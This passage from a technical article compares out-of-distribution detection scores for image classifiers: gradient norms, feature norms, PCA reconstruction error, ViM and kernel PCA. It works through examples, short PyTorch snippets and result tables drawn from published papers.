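The L2 norm responds more strongly to ties. Its output term is √(Σ p_c² − 1/C), which falls by a third between a fully confident prediction and a two-class tie. Its feature term can fall too. In the three-class example, the L2 norm of the features drops from 2 at the cat mean to 1.41 at the midpoint.

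For novel inputs, this sensitivity seems to be a disadvantage. As the previous section reported, the L2 norm did much worse than the L1 norm on ImageNet. That comparison changes both the feature and output terms, but Igoe and colleagues also tested output terms alone on the same ResNetv2-101. TV had an average AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.792 for maximum softmax probability, and did better on all four sets of novel images. One likely reason is that a novelty detector should accept a familiar photograph of two objects even when their classes tie, while an error detector should flag it because its label is suspect. Huang and colleagues compared the norms only on novel inputs, so their preference for L1 is weak evidence about which norm detects errors better.

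The score with a one-hot target reacts most strongly to ties between classes. It equals 2 · ‖h‖₁ · (1 − p_ŷ), where ‖h‖₁ is the feature size and p_ŷ is the probability of the predicted class. Novel inputs are expected to have uncertain predictions, which raise the score, and small features, which lower it. Dividing by the feature size instead of multiplying would make both raise the score, but the result would no longer be a gradient norm.

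A variant that Igoe and colleagues call ExGrad has the same conflict. It averages the gradient's size over all possible labels, weighted by the network's own probabilities, which at the last layer equals 2 · ‖h‖₁ · Σ p_c(1 − p_c). Its average AUROC was lower than the gradient norm's on ImageNet (0.694 against 0.864) but slightly higher on small datasets (0.925 against 0.906).

### What each factor contributes

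Huang and colleagues tested the two factors separately on the ResNetv2-101. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| Novel inputs | Feature size alone | Output term alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 77.84 | 66.14 | 50.03 |
| SUN | 61.90 | 69.49 | 46.48 |
| Places | 76.42 | 75.95 | 60.86 |
| Textures | 67.84 | 81.13 | 61.42 |
| Average | 71.00 | 73.18 | 54.70 |

Neither factor works well alone, but their product does better than both on every set. Feature size was the better factor on SUN and textures, and the output term was better on iNaturalist, so the two make partly different mistakes. The output term has a higher average AUROC, at 81.66% against 74.65% for feature size. Feature size therefore ranks inputs poorly overall but does relatively well near the 95% threshold.

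The two factors also overlap, so multiplying them counts some of the same evidence twice. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) reports that larger features are associated with larger logits and higher class probabilities. The typical cat in the three-class example showed the same pattern when its features doubled.

On smaller datasets, the feature term often made detection worse. Igoe and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10, and tested each network with the other two datasets as novel input. TV alone had an average AUROC of 0.935, the highest of any score they tried, and multiplying it by the feature size lowered this to 0.906. The product was worse on five of the six pairs, but it raised AUROC from 0.948 to 0.995 when a CIFAR-10 network was given house numbers.

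Huang and colleagues saw a similar split with their own CIFAR-10 network. The gradient norm had a better FPR95 than energy on house numbers (17.76% versus 49.80%) but a worse one on photographs of scenes (57.85% versus 46.48%). The gradient norm's good average on CIFAR-10 therefore depends partly on which novel images the testers chose.

### Whether gradients add anything

Igoe and colleagues conclude that the gradient norm's success has nothing to do with gradients. For the last-layer score, this follows from algebra. The feature vector and the prediction completely determine the gradient, so its norm contains no information that they lack.

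They also argue that the formula isn't special. When they replaced TV with negative energy and kept the feature term, the average AUROC on ImageNet rose from 0.864 to 0.879, improving on all four sets of novel images. Changing the exponent of the feature norm from 1 to 0.3 raised the average further, to 0.917. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because they chose the exponent using the test images.

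Igoe and colleagues also dispute Lee and AlRegib's explanation for gradient detectors, which is that a novel input produces large gradients because the network would have to learn new features to handle it. They argue that fitting a single image to a target requires no new features, since any change that corrects the output for that image is enough. They therefore built a score whose loss also includes one training image from every class, so that a crude change to the network would no longer fit. If the explanation were right, gradients from the whole network should have detected novel inputs better than gradients from the last layer. They did worse, with an average AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.925 for the last layer. The whole-network results varied widely between dataset pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.224, so this is evidence against the explanation but not a decisive refutation.

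The best reply uses the gradient's direction, which a norm discards. In *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) compute the gradient of the energy with respect to all the network's parameters and rescale each entry using the mean and variance of training gradients. They project the result onto a few directions, either the principal components of the training gradients or the average gradient of each class. Existing detectors then use this short vector in place of the usual features.

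On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, an ensemble of these detectors had an FPR95 of 19.55%, which is 11.15 points below the best baseline. ReAct, a detector that truncates unusually large activations, also beat that baseline on its own, with an FPR95 of 23.03% on the reduced gradients. The reduced gradients did not help every detector, however, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell by almost 15 points to 49.31%.

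These results show that whole-network gradients can be useful, but not whether the gradient itself is responsible. The gradient at an earlier layer's weights contains that layer's activations, just as the last-layer gradient contains h. A detector given those activations directly might do equally well.

*Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) compares the sizes of gradients and activations layer by layer, and finds that gradient size separates familiar from novel datasets where activation size overlaps. Novel inputs have larger gradients in this comparison, whereas they have smaller ones under the 2021 score. A detector that used the full pattern of activations, rather than only their size, might still do as well as one that used gradients.

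The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Igoe and colleagues accept that gradients may contain useful information. They deny only that earlier methods had extracted anything from gradients that simpler methods could not provide. They are right about the last-layer gradient norm, which is one way of combining feature size with confidence. Anyone who uses it should compare it with other combinations, such as feature size times energy.

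### When novel inputs have large features

Novel images usually produce smaller features than training images, and the way networks are trained gives some reason to expect this. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) explains that the logits are dot products of features and weights, so training with the usual cross-entropy loss pushes the features of training images to be large. But the same paper notes that unrecognizable patterns and adversarial images, which are altered to mislead the network, can also activate a network's filters.

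Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, dispute the general rule. They argue that the evidence for it comes mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time, and show that novel images can have larger features than familiar ones in off-the-shelf ImageNet networks. When this happens, the feature term shifts the gradient norm in the wrong direction.

Müller and Hein found that feature size also varies widely among familiar images in SwinV2, a vision transformer, both between classes and within them. Using a single gradient-norm threshold for all classes would probably cause more false alarms for classes with small features. A user can check this by counting false alarms per class on held-out images.

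The Mahalanobis distance has the opposite bias. On SwinV2, it scored images with large features as novel and images with small features as familiar, whether or not they were. Plain black or single-color images often produce small features, so this distance can miss them, while the gradient norm's feature term helps catch them. Conversely, *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* describes how a detector that models feature density could flag a perfect image of a cat as novel merely because its features are unusually large.

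Müller and Hein address this by scaling every feature vector to unit length before computing the distance. This improved the Mahalanobis distance on 41 of 44 ImageNet networks and lowered its average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. Variation in feature length evidently hurt that detector, but length may still be a useful signal on its own.

Most vision transformers apply layer normalization shortly before the head. This step subtracts the mean of a vector's D entries and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned offset. After the division, every vector has an L2 norm of √D, so doubling the incoming vector does not change h.

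The L1 norm can still vary after normalization. For example, (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) both have a mean of 0 and an L2 norm of 2, but their L1 norms are 4 and 3.46. The feature term therefore reflects how evenly the activity is spread over the features instead of how strong it was before normalization. The learned weights and offsets add further variation. Some transformers, including SwinV2, also average many normalized vectors into one. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, so the averages again differ in length.

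Normalization thus removes the overall scale but not all variation in feature size. Consistent with this, Müller and Hein found that the norms varied strongly in DeiT3, another vision transformer, but less in a transformer trained with a carefully chosen mix of augmentation and regularization. The remaining variation seems to depend heavily on the training recipe.

Even small differences in ‖h‖₁ decide how the score ranks confident predictions, because these all have nearly the same TV. If a user has some sample novel images, the simplest test is to compute the AUROC of ‖h‖₁ alone. A value below 50% means that ‖h‖₁ ranks novel and familiar images in the wrong order more often than not. In that case, TV or maximum softmax probability without the feature term is the safer choice.

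## Measuring reconstruction error with ordinary PCA

Reconstruction error depends on both the size and the direction of the feature vector, while the gradient-norm score uses only its size. Using reconstruction error to detect novel images relies on the assumption that the features of familiar images vary mostly along a few directions, and that those of novel images vary along others as well. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training features vary most. The error is the length of the part of a feature vector that those directions cannot reproduce. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2020) was an early paper to use this error as a confidence score for novel inputs.

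### The procedure

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set out the ordinary method before modifying it:

1. Run the training images through the finished network and store their feature vectors. PCA does not need their labels.
2. Compute the mean μ of these vectors and subtract it from each one.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of the centred vectors.
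4. Find its eigenvectors and keep the q with the largest eigenvalues, as the columns of a matrix U. Each eigenvalue is proportional to the variance of the training features along its eigenvector.
5. For a new image, subtract the same μ from its feature vector h and project the result onto the q directions, which gives UUᵀ(h − μ).
6. Measure the length of the remainder:

e(h) = ‖(h − μ) − UUᵀ(h − μ)‖₂

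Fang and colleagues prove that e(h) also equals the length of the projection of h − μ onto the discarded eigenvectors. By the Pythagorean theorem, e(h)² is ‖h − μ‖² minus the squared length of the projection of h − μ onto the retained eigenvectors.

In PyTorch, the score for a batch of feature vectors `h` is `(x - x @ U @ U.T).norm(dim=1)`, where `x = h - mu`. The function `torch.linalg.eigh` sorts eigenvalues from smallest to largest, so `U` must hold the last q columns of the eigenvector matrix it returns. Taking the first q would keep the directions in which the training features vary least.

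Ordinary PCA chooses the q-dimensional subspace through the mean that minimizes the total squared reconstruction error on the training features. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) builds on this property but adds outlier exposure, or training on example outliers, which ordinary PCA does not require.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose four training images have the feature vectors (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their mean is zero. Before dividing by the number of images, the eigenvalue is 36 along (1, 1)/√2 and 4 along (1, −1)/√2. With q = 1, the subspace is the line through the origin in the direction (1, 1).

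A new image has h = (3, 1). Its coordinate along the principal direction is (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83, so its reconstruction is (2, 2). The remainder is (1, −1), with length √2 ≈ 1.41. Two of the training vectors have the same error, so the error is no reason to suspect this image.

A novel input at (4, 4) lies farther out than any training vector, but it is on the line, so its reconstruction is also (4, 4). Its error is 0, and the detector misses it. A feature vector of (400, 400) would also have an error of 0, because the score doesn't measure distance along the subspace. The Mahalanobis distance would flag that vector because it includes distance in every direction.

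### Choosing q

Users usually choose q by explained variance, the sum of the q largest eigenvalues divided by the sum of all of them. They set a target and take the smallest q that reaches it. In the example, the first direction explains 36/40, or 90%, of the variance, so a target of 90% gives q = 1.

A target of 95% would give q = 2, making the subspace the whole plane and the error 0 for every input. When q is too large, the subspace reconstructs novel inputs as well as it does familiar ones. If q is too small, ordinary variation among familiar images counts as error. With q = 0, the score is the distance from the mean, so the training vector (3, 3), which scores 4.24, looks more suspicious than (3, 1), which scores 3.16.

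Researchers have kept very different numbers of directions. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, mention a target of 95% of the variance but kept about 90% in their experiments. This took 256 of the 2,048 directions for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but only 9 of 512 for a ResNet-34 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, used 1,000 directions for networks with more than 1,500 features and 512 for the others. *In or Out?* (2023) follows nearly the same rule but keeps half the directions in networks with fewer than 768 features.

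Both Guan's and Wang's groups report that performance changes little over a wide range of q. However, they tested scores that combine the error with the logits, which can mask a poor choice of subspace, so the error alone may be more sensitive to q. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) reports such sensitivity in a related method, the autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow bottleneck and then reproduces it. For one familiar class, widening the bottleneck from 2 numbers to 32 raised FPR95 from 27% to almost 100%. Autoencoders are non-linear, so these sizes don't carry over to PCA.

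Explained variance measures how well the subspace fits familiar images but doesn't show how poorly it fits novel ones. If sample novel images are available, it is therefore better to compare several values of q on them, then measure the final performance on different novel images.

### What the score assumes about the decision boundary

PCA uses neither the head's weights W nor its constants b, so replacing the head could change every prediction without changing any reconstruction error. The score therefore does not indicate which side of a boundary an input is on.

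We can see the consequences by adding a two-class head to the example. Class A has the logit h₁ + h₂ and class B has the logit −h₁ − h₂. The decision boundary is therefore the line h₁ + h₂ = 0, which is perpendicular to the principal direction.

| Feature vector | True class | Prediction | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | B | A, 0.60 | 0 |
| (4, 0) | A | A, 0.9997 | 2.83 |

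The image at (0.1, 0.1) is misclassified and lies almost on the boundary, but it has the lowest possible reconstruction error. The image at (4, 0) is unusual, but it is correctly classified and far from the boundary. Its reconstruction error is twice that of any training vector. A user who relied on reconstruction error would therefore accept the incorrect prediction for the first image and reject the correct prediction for the second. Maximum softmax probability ranks the two images correctly.

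Neural collapse explains why this can happen beyond the three-class example. Under neural collapse, the rows of the head's weight matrix align with the centred class means, which span the main directions of the training features. An input's features can then move within the principal subspace and cross a decision boundary without changing the reconstruction error. Moving them perpendicular to the subspace changes the error but leaves the logits the same. In the three-class example, the airplane that the network mistook for a truck lies on the plane of the training features, so its error is 0, the same as the typical cat's.

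Real networks only approximate this limit. Blur or clutter that causes a wrong prediction may also push the features out of the subspace, and the score would then detect the error. But this works only if the misclassified image is unusual in a way that PCA can measure, and many misclassified images are ordinary ones that resemble two classes.

### The part of a feature vector that the head cannot see

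The null space of a head is the set of vectors v for which Wv = 0. Adding such a vector to h leaves every logit unchanged. A head with more features than classes always has nonzero vectors in its null space. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the null space has at least 1,048 dimensions. In the three-class example, it has one dimension, along (1, 1, 1), which is why the fabric pattern had the same logits as the cat.

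*Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) proposes flagging inputs whose features have a large component in the null space. Wang and colleagues define the score as the length of the part of h outside the null space divided by the length of h, so a low value suggests a novel input. This score separates the typical cat (0.82) from the fabric pattern (0.33).

The null space depends only on the head's weights, while the directions that PCA discards depend on the training features, so the two can differ. PCA keeps a direction that the head ignores if the training features vary widely along it, and discards one that the head uses if they vary very little along it.

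Wang and colleagues compared the null-space score with a version of PCA error that they call the residual. They used BiT, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with textures as the novel images. The AUROC was 95.5% for the null-space score, 97.7% for the residual, and 86.9% for the best score that used only logits or probabilities.

To compute the residual, Wang and colleagues subtract the point o = −W⁺b from the features, where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, instead of subtracting the training mean as in ordinary PCA. If there is a point where all logits are zero, o is such a point. They then keep the main directions of the training features relative to o. Although the origin depends on the head's weights, the residual contains no information about which class the head would predict.

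The change of centre can affect the choice of q. The three class means in the earlier example lie on a plane, so two directions are enough for ordinary PCA. The residual is measured from o, which is the origin when b = 0. The plane doesn't pass through the origin, so three directions are needed to contain the same means. With only three features, those directions span the whole space, and even the fabric pattern would have a residual of 0. With 2,048 features, one extra direction makes little difference.

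### ViM: adding the residual to the logits

Wang and colleagues designed virtual-logit matching (ViM) to combine the residual with the information in the logits. The method multiplies the residual by a constant α and treats the result as the logit of an additional class, "novel". It then applies softmax to all C + 1 logits, and the probability of the added class is the score. The constant puts the residual on the same scale as the logits:

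α = (mean highest logit on training images) / (mean residual on training images)

Suppose these means are 12 and 3, so α is 4. Two new images both have a negative energy of 14, so the energy score can't separate them. One has a residual of 2.5, which gives it a virtual logit of 10 and a "novel" probability of 0.02. The other has a residual of 4, a virtual logit of 16 and a probability of 0.88.

Ranking inputs by this probability is the same as ranking them by

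α · residual − log Σ exp(z_j)

The second term is the negative energy, so ViM is the energy score with a scaled residual added. The score therefore depends on the head's weights, but it doesn't measure distance to the decision boundary. If one class has a logit of 10 and the rest are far lower, the negative energy is 10.00. If two classes tie at 10, it is 10.69, so the tied input scores as slightly more familiar. ViM can detect an input near a boundary only if the input's logits are low or its residual is large.

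The table gives FPR95 in percent for the BiT network. OpenImage-O is a varied set of 17,632 photographs that human labelers judged to show no ImageNet class. ImageNet-O contains images chosen because they fool detectors.

| Novel inputs | Energy | Residual | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 73.42 | 67.85 | 43.96 |
| Textures | 73.91 | 11.16 | 4.69 |
| iNaturalist | 74.98 | 80.41 | 55.71 |
| ImageNet-O | 96.40 | 65.50 | 61.50 |
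| Average | 79.68 | 56.23 | 41.46 |

ViM did better than either of its parts on every set. The residual alone worked very well on textures but poorly on iNaturalist's plants and animals. This may be because the residuals averaged 8.16 on textures but only 4.65 on iNaturalist, the lowest average of the four sets. A photograph of an unfamiliar plant probably produces much the same combinations of features as the plants and animals in ImageNet.

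ViM's advantage over energy doesn't hold for every network. Guan and colleagues tested ViM on a ResNet-50, using scenes from SUN and Places instead of OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O. Its average FPR95 was 61.81%, against 58.41% for energy. ViM was far better on textures (14.95% against 53.72%) and worse on the other three sets. On a MobileNet it averaged 79.44%, against 62.39% for energy.

### Why plain PCA error separates poorly

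Fang and colleagues measured plain PCA error alone on the same kind of ResNet-50 and the same four sets. Its AUROC was 87.77% on textures, 52.01% on iNaturalist, 45.19% on Places and 44.86% on SUN. On Places and SUN, which are both sets of scenes, novel images tended to have smaller errors than familiar ones.

Guan and colleagues explain this by splitting the error into two factors:

e(h) = ‖h − μ‖ · sin θ

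The reconstruction error is the length of the centred feature vector times sin θ, where θ is the angle between the vector and its projection onto the subspace. They found that novel images tend to have larger angles, as the method assumes, but also shorter centred vectors, so the two effects cancel. For example, a familiar image with length 20 and sin θ = 0.3 has an error of 6, and so does a novel image with length 15 and sin θ = 0.4.

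Guan and colleagues estimated bounds on the average squared length of the feature vectors to check that the difference in length was not an artefact of skewed feature values. The average was at least 393 for ImageNet images, while for novel images it was at most 388 on textures, 370 on iNaturalist, 335 on SUN and 334 on Places. Plain PCA error did best on textures, next best on iNaturalist and worst on the two sets of scenes. This order fits the explanation based on vector length, though there are only four datasets. They do not explain why novel images have shorter vectors.

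Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in a longer paper also titled *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give another reason. PCA centres novel features on the mean of the training features, because their own mean is unknown, and the gap between the two means makes the projections misleading. The average squared error of novel inputs is their variance along the discarded directions plus the squared gap between the means along those directions, so the gap can only increase it. The gap can't be the whole explanation, because the errors on scenes were too small. Guan and colleagues' explanation accounts for the small errors more directly.

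Faulty test images can't explain an AUROC below 50% either. Wang and colleagues object that many pictures in SUN and Places are indistinguishable from familiar ones, but such pictures would only pull AUROC towards 50%.

### Dividing by length and multiplying by another score

Guan and colleagues' remedy is to divide the error by the length of the feature vector:

r(h) = e(h) / ‖h‖₂

The score r divides the reconstruction error by ‖h‖. Dividing by ‖h − μ‖ would give exactly sin θ, and the two are equivalent only when the mean is zero. In the two-dimensional example, (3, 1) and (6, 2) both have r = 0.45, although the plain error of (6, 2) is twice as large. The novel input at (4, 4) still scores 0 because its reconstruction error is already zero before the division.

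They report that r alone still separates familiar from novel images only weakly, so they multiply it into another score. With energy, the combined score is

D(h) = (1 − r(h)) · log Σ exp(z_j)

and a high value indicates a familiar input. The table shows FPR95 in percent on ResNet-50, with the plain PCA results from Fang and colleagues for comparison. The ReAct columns use the energy computed from truncated activations.

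| Novel inputs | Plain PCA error | Energy | Energy × (1 − r) | ReAct | ReAct × (1 − r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 95.46 | 55.72 | 50.36 | 20.38 | 10.17 |
| SUN | 97.98 | 59.26 | 54.19 | 24.20 | 18.50 |
| Places | 97.99 | 64.92 | 64.13 | 33.85 | 27.31 |
| Textures | 46.22 | 53.72 | 29.33 | 47.30 | 18.67 |
| Average | 84.41 | 58.41 | 49.50 | 31.43 | 18.66 |

The average for energy fell from 58.41% to 49.50%, and about two-thirds of that improvement came from textures. The improvement on Places was less than one point. The same treatment lowered the average for maximum softmax probability by less, from 66.95% to 62.71%.

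Results on smaller datasets were mixed. On a CIFAR-10 network, multiplying energy by 1 − r raised the average FPR95 from 24.71% to 25.19%, although AUROC improved by a point. On a CIFAR-100 network, it lowered the average FPR95 from 68.13% to 57.21%. In the supplement by Guan and colleagues, multiplying the ReAct score by 1 − r on the same CIFAR-100 network lowered FPR95 from 43% to 25% on house numbers and from 53% to 36% on textures, but raised it from 71% to 80% on photographs of places.

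Multiplication avoids a weight like ViM's α, which Guan and colleagues count as an advantage, but adding a constant to every logit can then change the ranking. Suppose one image has 1 − r = 0.7 and a negative energy of 10, and another has 1 − r = 0.5 and a negative energy of 15. Their products are 7 and 7.5. Adding 10 to every logit changes neither the predictions nor the energy ranking, but the products become 14 and 12.5, which reverses their order. ViM's sum keeps the same ranking once α is fixed, because the shift changes every score by the same amount.

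It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the subspace. When familiar and novel images have similar plain errors, r differs mainly because their feature vectors differ in length. Igoe and colleagues had already found that energy multiplied by feature size works well on ImageNet. Guan and colleagues don't report that product as a baseline, so anyone who computes r should include it in the comparison.

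## Replacing ordinary PCA with kernel PCA

The reconstruction error of ordinary PCA measures how far a feature vector lies from a flat subspace. Fang and colleagues suggest that this error separates familiar and novel images so poorly because the two groups overlap in ways that no flat subspace can resolve. They instead use kernel PCA, which applies a non-linear map Φ to every feature vector and then runs ordinary PCA on the mapped vectors. A suitable map can make a curved region of the original feature space nearly flat.

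Finding that map is the hard part. A kernel is a function k(a, b) that gives the dot product of two mapped vectors, Φ(a)·Φ(b), so choosing a kernel amounts to choosing a map. Kernel PCA does not specify which kernel to use, and several standard ones do no better than chance here.

Fang and colleagues based their kernels on an existing nearest-neighbour detector, which scales all feature vectors to unit length and measures the distance from a new vector to the closest training vectors. The detector performs notably worse without the scaling. Scaling to unit length is the feature map of the cosine kernel, and a Gaussian kernel on the scaled vectors depends only on the distance between them. CoP uses only the scaling, while CoRP also uses the Gaussian kernel.

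### CoP, step by step

1. Divide each training feature vector by its length, which gives Φ(h) = h/‖h‖₂.
2. Compute the mean μ_Φ of the scaled vectors and subtract it from each one.
3. Compute the covariance matrix and keep the q eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, as the columns of U_Φ.
4. For a new image, scale its feature vector in the same way and compute the error in the mapped space:

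e_Φ(h) = ‖(Φ(h) − μ_Φ) − U_Φ U_Φᵀ(Φ(h) − μ_Φ)‖₂

This resembles the ratio r(h) of the previous section, which divides the ordinary error by the feature vector's length. But CoP divides each feature vector by its length before fitting the subspace, so training images with long feature vectors no longer dominate it. In that section's two-dimensional example, the four training vectors lay along two diagonals, at different distances from the origin. After scaling, they are all at distance 1 and the variance is the same in every direction, so PCA can't single out a principal direction.

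### CoRP, step by step

CoRP inserts another map between steps 1 and 2. The Gaussian kernel is

k(a, b) = exp(−γ‖a − b‖²)

where γ sets its width, and a larger γ means a narrower kernel. The exact map for this kernel has infinitely many coordinates. Random Fourier features approximate it with M coordinates:

φ(x) = √(2/M) · [cos(ω₁·x + u₁), …, cos(ω_M·x + u_M)]

Each ω_i is a random vector whose D entries are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2γ. Each u_i is a random number between 0 and 2π. CoRP's full map is Φ(h) = φ(h/‖h‖₂), and the remaining steps are the same as for CoP.

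A trigonometric identity explains why this works. For any two vectors x and y,

2 cos(ω·x + u) cos(ω·y + u) = cos(ω·(x − y)) + cos(ω·(x + y) + 2u)

The last term averages to zero because u is uniform over a full circle. The term before it averages to exp(−γ‖x − y‖²) when ω has variance 2γ. The dot product of φ(x) and φ(y) is the mean of M such products, so it approaches the Gaussian kernel as M grows. With M = 4,096, the dot product's random error has a standard deviation between 0.011 and 0.016.

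In PyTorch, the map takes two lines:

```
x = torch.nn.functional.normalize(h, dim=1)
phi = (2 / M) ** 0.5 * torch.cos(x @ w + u)
```

Here `w` is `torch.randn(D, M) * (2 * gamma) ** 0.5` and `u` is `2 * torch.pi * torch.rand(M)`. Both need to be drawn once and saved, because a subspace fitted with one random draw is meaningless for features mapped with another.

Fang and colleagues write the distribution of ω as N(0, √(2γ)I). Here √(2γ) has to be the standard deviation. If code uses it as the variance, the kernel will have width √(γ/2) instead of γ. With γ = 8, for example, the width would be 2.

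### What unit length discards

The three-class example from the first section shows what each map changes. The training features are (2, 0, 0) for the typical cat, (0, 2, 0) for the typical airplane and (0, 0, 2) for the typical truck. PCA keeps two directions. The last column uses the exact Gaussian kernel with γ = 1, which CoRP approximates.

| Image | Feature vector | Ordinary PCA error | CoP error | Cosine-Gaussian error |
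|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat, doubled | (4, 0, 0) | 1.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | (1.9, 0.1, 0) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Airplane on a runway | (0, 0.9, 1.1) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Fabric pattern | (4, 2, 2) | 3.46 | 0.37 | 0.66 |

Doubling or halving the cat's feature vector leaves its unit-length version at (1, 0, 0), so neither kernel method can detect the change. If a novel image differs from familiar cats only in having weaker features, CoP and CoRP will miss it, although the gradient norm's feature term could detect it. Discarding length is still worthwhile for reconstruction error on ImageNet, because novel images there tend to have shorter feature vectors, which reduce the ordinary error even when their direction is unusual.

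The misclassified airplane is more surprising because it had an ordinary PCA error of 0, since it lies on the plane through the three class means. Scaling to unit length puts every vector on a sphere that bulges away from that plane between the classes, so an input with mixed evidence lands off the plane. The error therefore responds to some inputs near a decision boundary, even though neither method uses the head's weights.

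For CoP, this effect fades as the number of classes grows. If C class means have equal length and are perpendicular to each other, as here, an exact tie between two classes has a CoP error of (√2 − 1)/√C, which is 0.24 for three classes and 0.013 for 1,000. With the exact Gaussian kernel and γ = 1, the tie's error stays at about 0.67 for any number of classes, because a narrow enough kernel makes the score depend mainly on whether any class mean is close, which is roughly what a nearest-neighbour detector measures.

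Real classes spread around their means, so familiar images also have reconstruction errors well above zero, and a tie may not stand out. Fang and colleagues tested only novel inputs, so the case for using CoRP to detect classification errors rests only on geometry so far. The dog has almost the same direction as the cat, and all three methods can still barely detect it.

### Why a Gaussian kernel alone fails

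Fang and colleagues tested whether the Gaussian kernel could replace the scaling step instead of following it. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and also tried two other kernels. The table shows averages over four sets of novel images, in percent.

| Kernel | FPR95 without scaling | AUROC without scaling | FPR95 with scaling | AUROC with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.41 | 57.46 | 58.40 (CoP) | 83.86 |
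| Gaussian | 94.88 | 50.60 | 48.60 (CoRP) | 87.53 |
| Laplacian | 94.82 | 50.17 | 62.54 | 80.60 |
| Polynomial | 96.91 | 47.22 | 68.01 | 77.95 |

Without scaling, the Gaussian kernel performs at chance, worse than ordinary PCA. Fang and colleagues attribute this to a difference in length between the feature vectors of familiar and novel inputs, which the cosine kernel removes.

A more specific explanation is that the unscaled feature vectors are too far apart for the kernel. Two feature vectors of length 20 that are 60° apart have a squared distance of 400, so with γ = 1 their kernel value is exp(−400), which is effectively zero. Scaling both vectors to length 1 reduces the squared distance to 1 and raises the kernel value to 0.37. When every pair of different images has a kernel value near zero, the mapped vectors are all nearly perpendicular, and no small set of directions describes them.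 Every new image is then about equally far from the subspace, so the AUROC is 50%.

A much smaller γ would avoid this, but the reconstruction errors would then rank images almost as ordinary PCA does, which also works poorly. Scaling the features to unit length puts all squared distances between 0 and 4, or between 0 and 2 if the features are non-negative, so a single kernel width can suit the whole dataset.

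The other two kernels also improved with scaling but did worse than scaling alone, so non-linearity is evidently not enough to improve detection. The Laplacian kernel depends on the sum of absolute differences between two vectors, and the polynomial kernel depends on a power of their dot product.

### Results on ImageNet

The next table gives FPR95 in percent for the same ResNet-50. Energy is included because it needs no fitting.

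| Novel inputs | Energy | Nearest neighbours | CoP | CoRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72 | 59.00 | 67.25 | 50.07 |
| SUN | 59.26 | 68.82 | 75.53 | 62.56 |
| Places | 64.92 | 76.28 | 82.48 | 72.76 |
| Textures | 53.72 | 11.77 | 8.33 | 9.02 |
| Average | 58.41 | 53.97 | 58.40 | 48.60 |

Scaling to unit length accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary PCA, lowering the average from 84.41% to 58.40%. The Gaussian kernel lowers it by almost ten more points. CoRP beats nearest neighbours on all four sets, while CoP does so only on textures.

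CoRP's results vary widely across the four test sets. It accepts 9.02% of the textures but 72.76% of the photographs from Places. Its lead over energy on average comes almost entirely from textures. On the other three sets, CoRP accepts an average of 61.80%, against 59.97% for energy. A user who expects unfamiliar scenes rather than unfamiliar textures would do slightly better with energy on this network.

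On a ResNet-50 trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together, CoRP averaged 32.11%, CoP 35.47% and nearest neighbours 38.47%. The gap between CoP and CoRP is much smaller here, perhaps because this training already arranges the features by direction. Fang and colleagues write that both of their methods beat every baseline on each set, but the energy score did slightly better than CoRP on iNaturalist (23.00% against 23.61%) and Places (51.59% against 53.52%).

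With an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, CoRP averaged 27.34% over five novel datasets, compared with 30.77% for nearest neighbours and 37.78% for CoP. CoP did especially badly on iSUN, a set of scene photographs, with 53.71% against 21.49% for CoRP.

### Multiplying the error into another score

Fang and colleagues also combined their reconstruction errors with other scores as in the previous section, for example by multiplying energy by 1 − e_Φ. The table shows average FPR95 in percent on the ordinary ResNet-50, with the length-normalized PCA error r for comparison.

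| Base score | Alone | With r | With CoP | With CoRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 66.95 | 62.71 | 62.28 | 54.46 |
| Energy | 58.41 | 49.50 | 47.02 | 32.65 |
| ReAct | 31.43 | 18.66 | 19.73 | 17.68 |

The paper's best average on ImageNet, 17.68%, comes from combining CoRP's reconstruction error with a strong score based on the logits. CoRP alone gets 48.60%. The combined result shows that the error adds something to the logit score, not that reconstruction error alone detects novel images that well. The combined score also depends on the head, while CoRP's own error does not.

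The ReAct result is weak evidence even for the kernel, because r already brings average FPR95 down to 18.66% and the kernel lowers it by only about one more point. That gain comes from textures, where FPR95 fell from 18.67% to 12.57%. On the other three sets, CoRP was slightly worse than r. The energy result is better evidence, because replacing r with CoRP lowered FPR95 by 12 to 24 points on each of the four sets.

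### Computing cost

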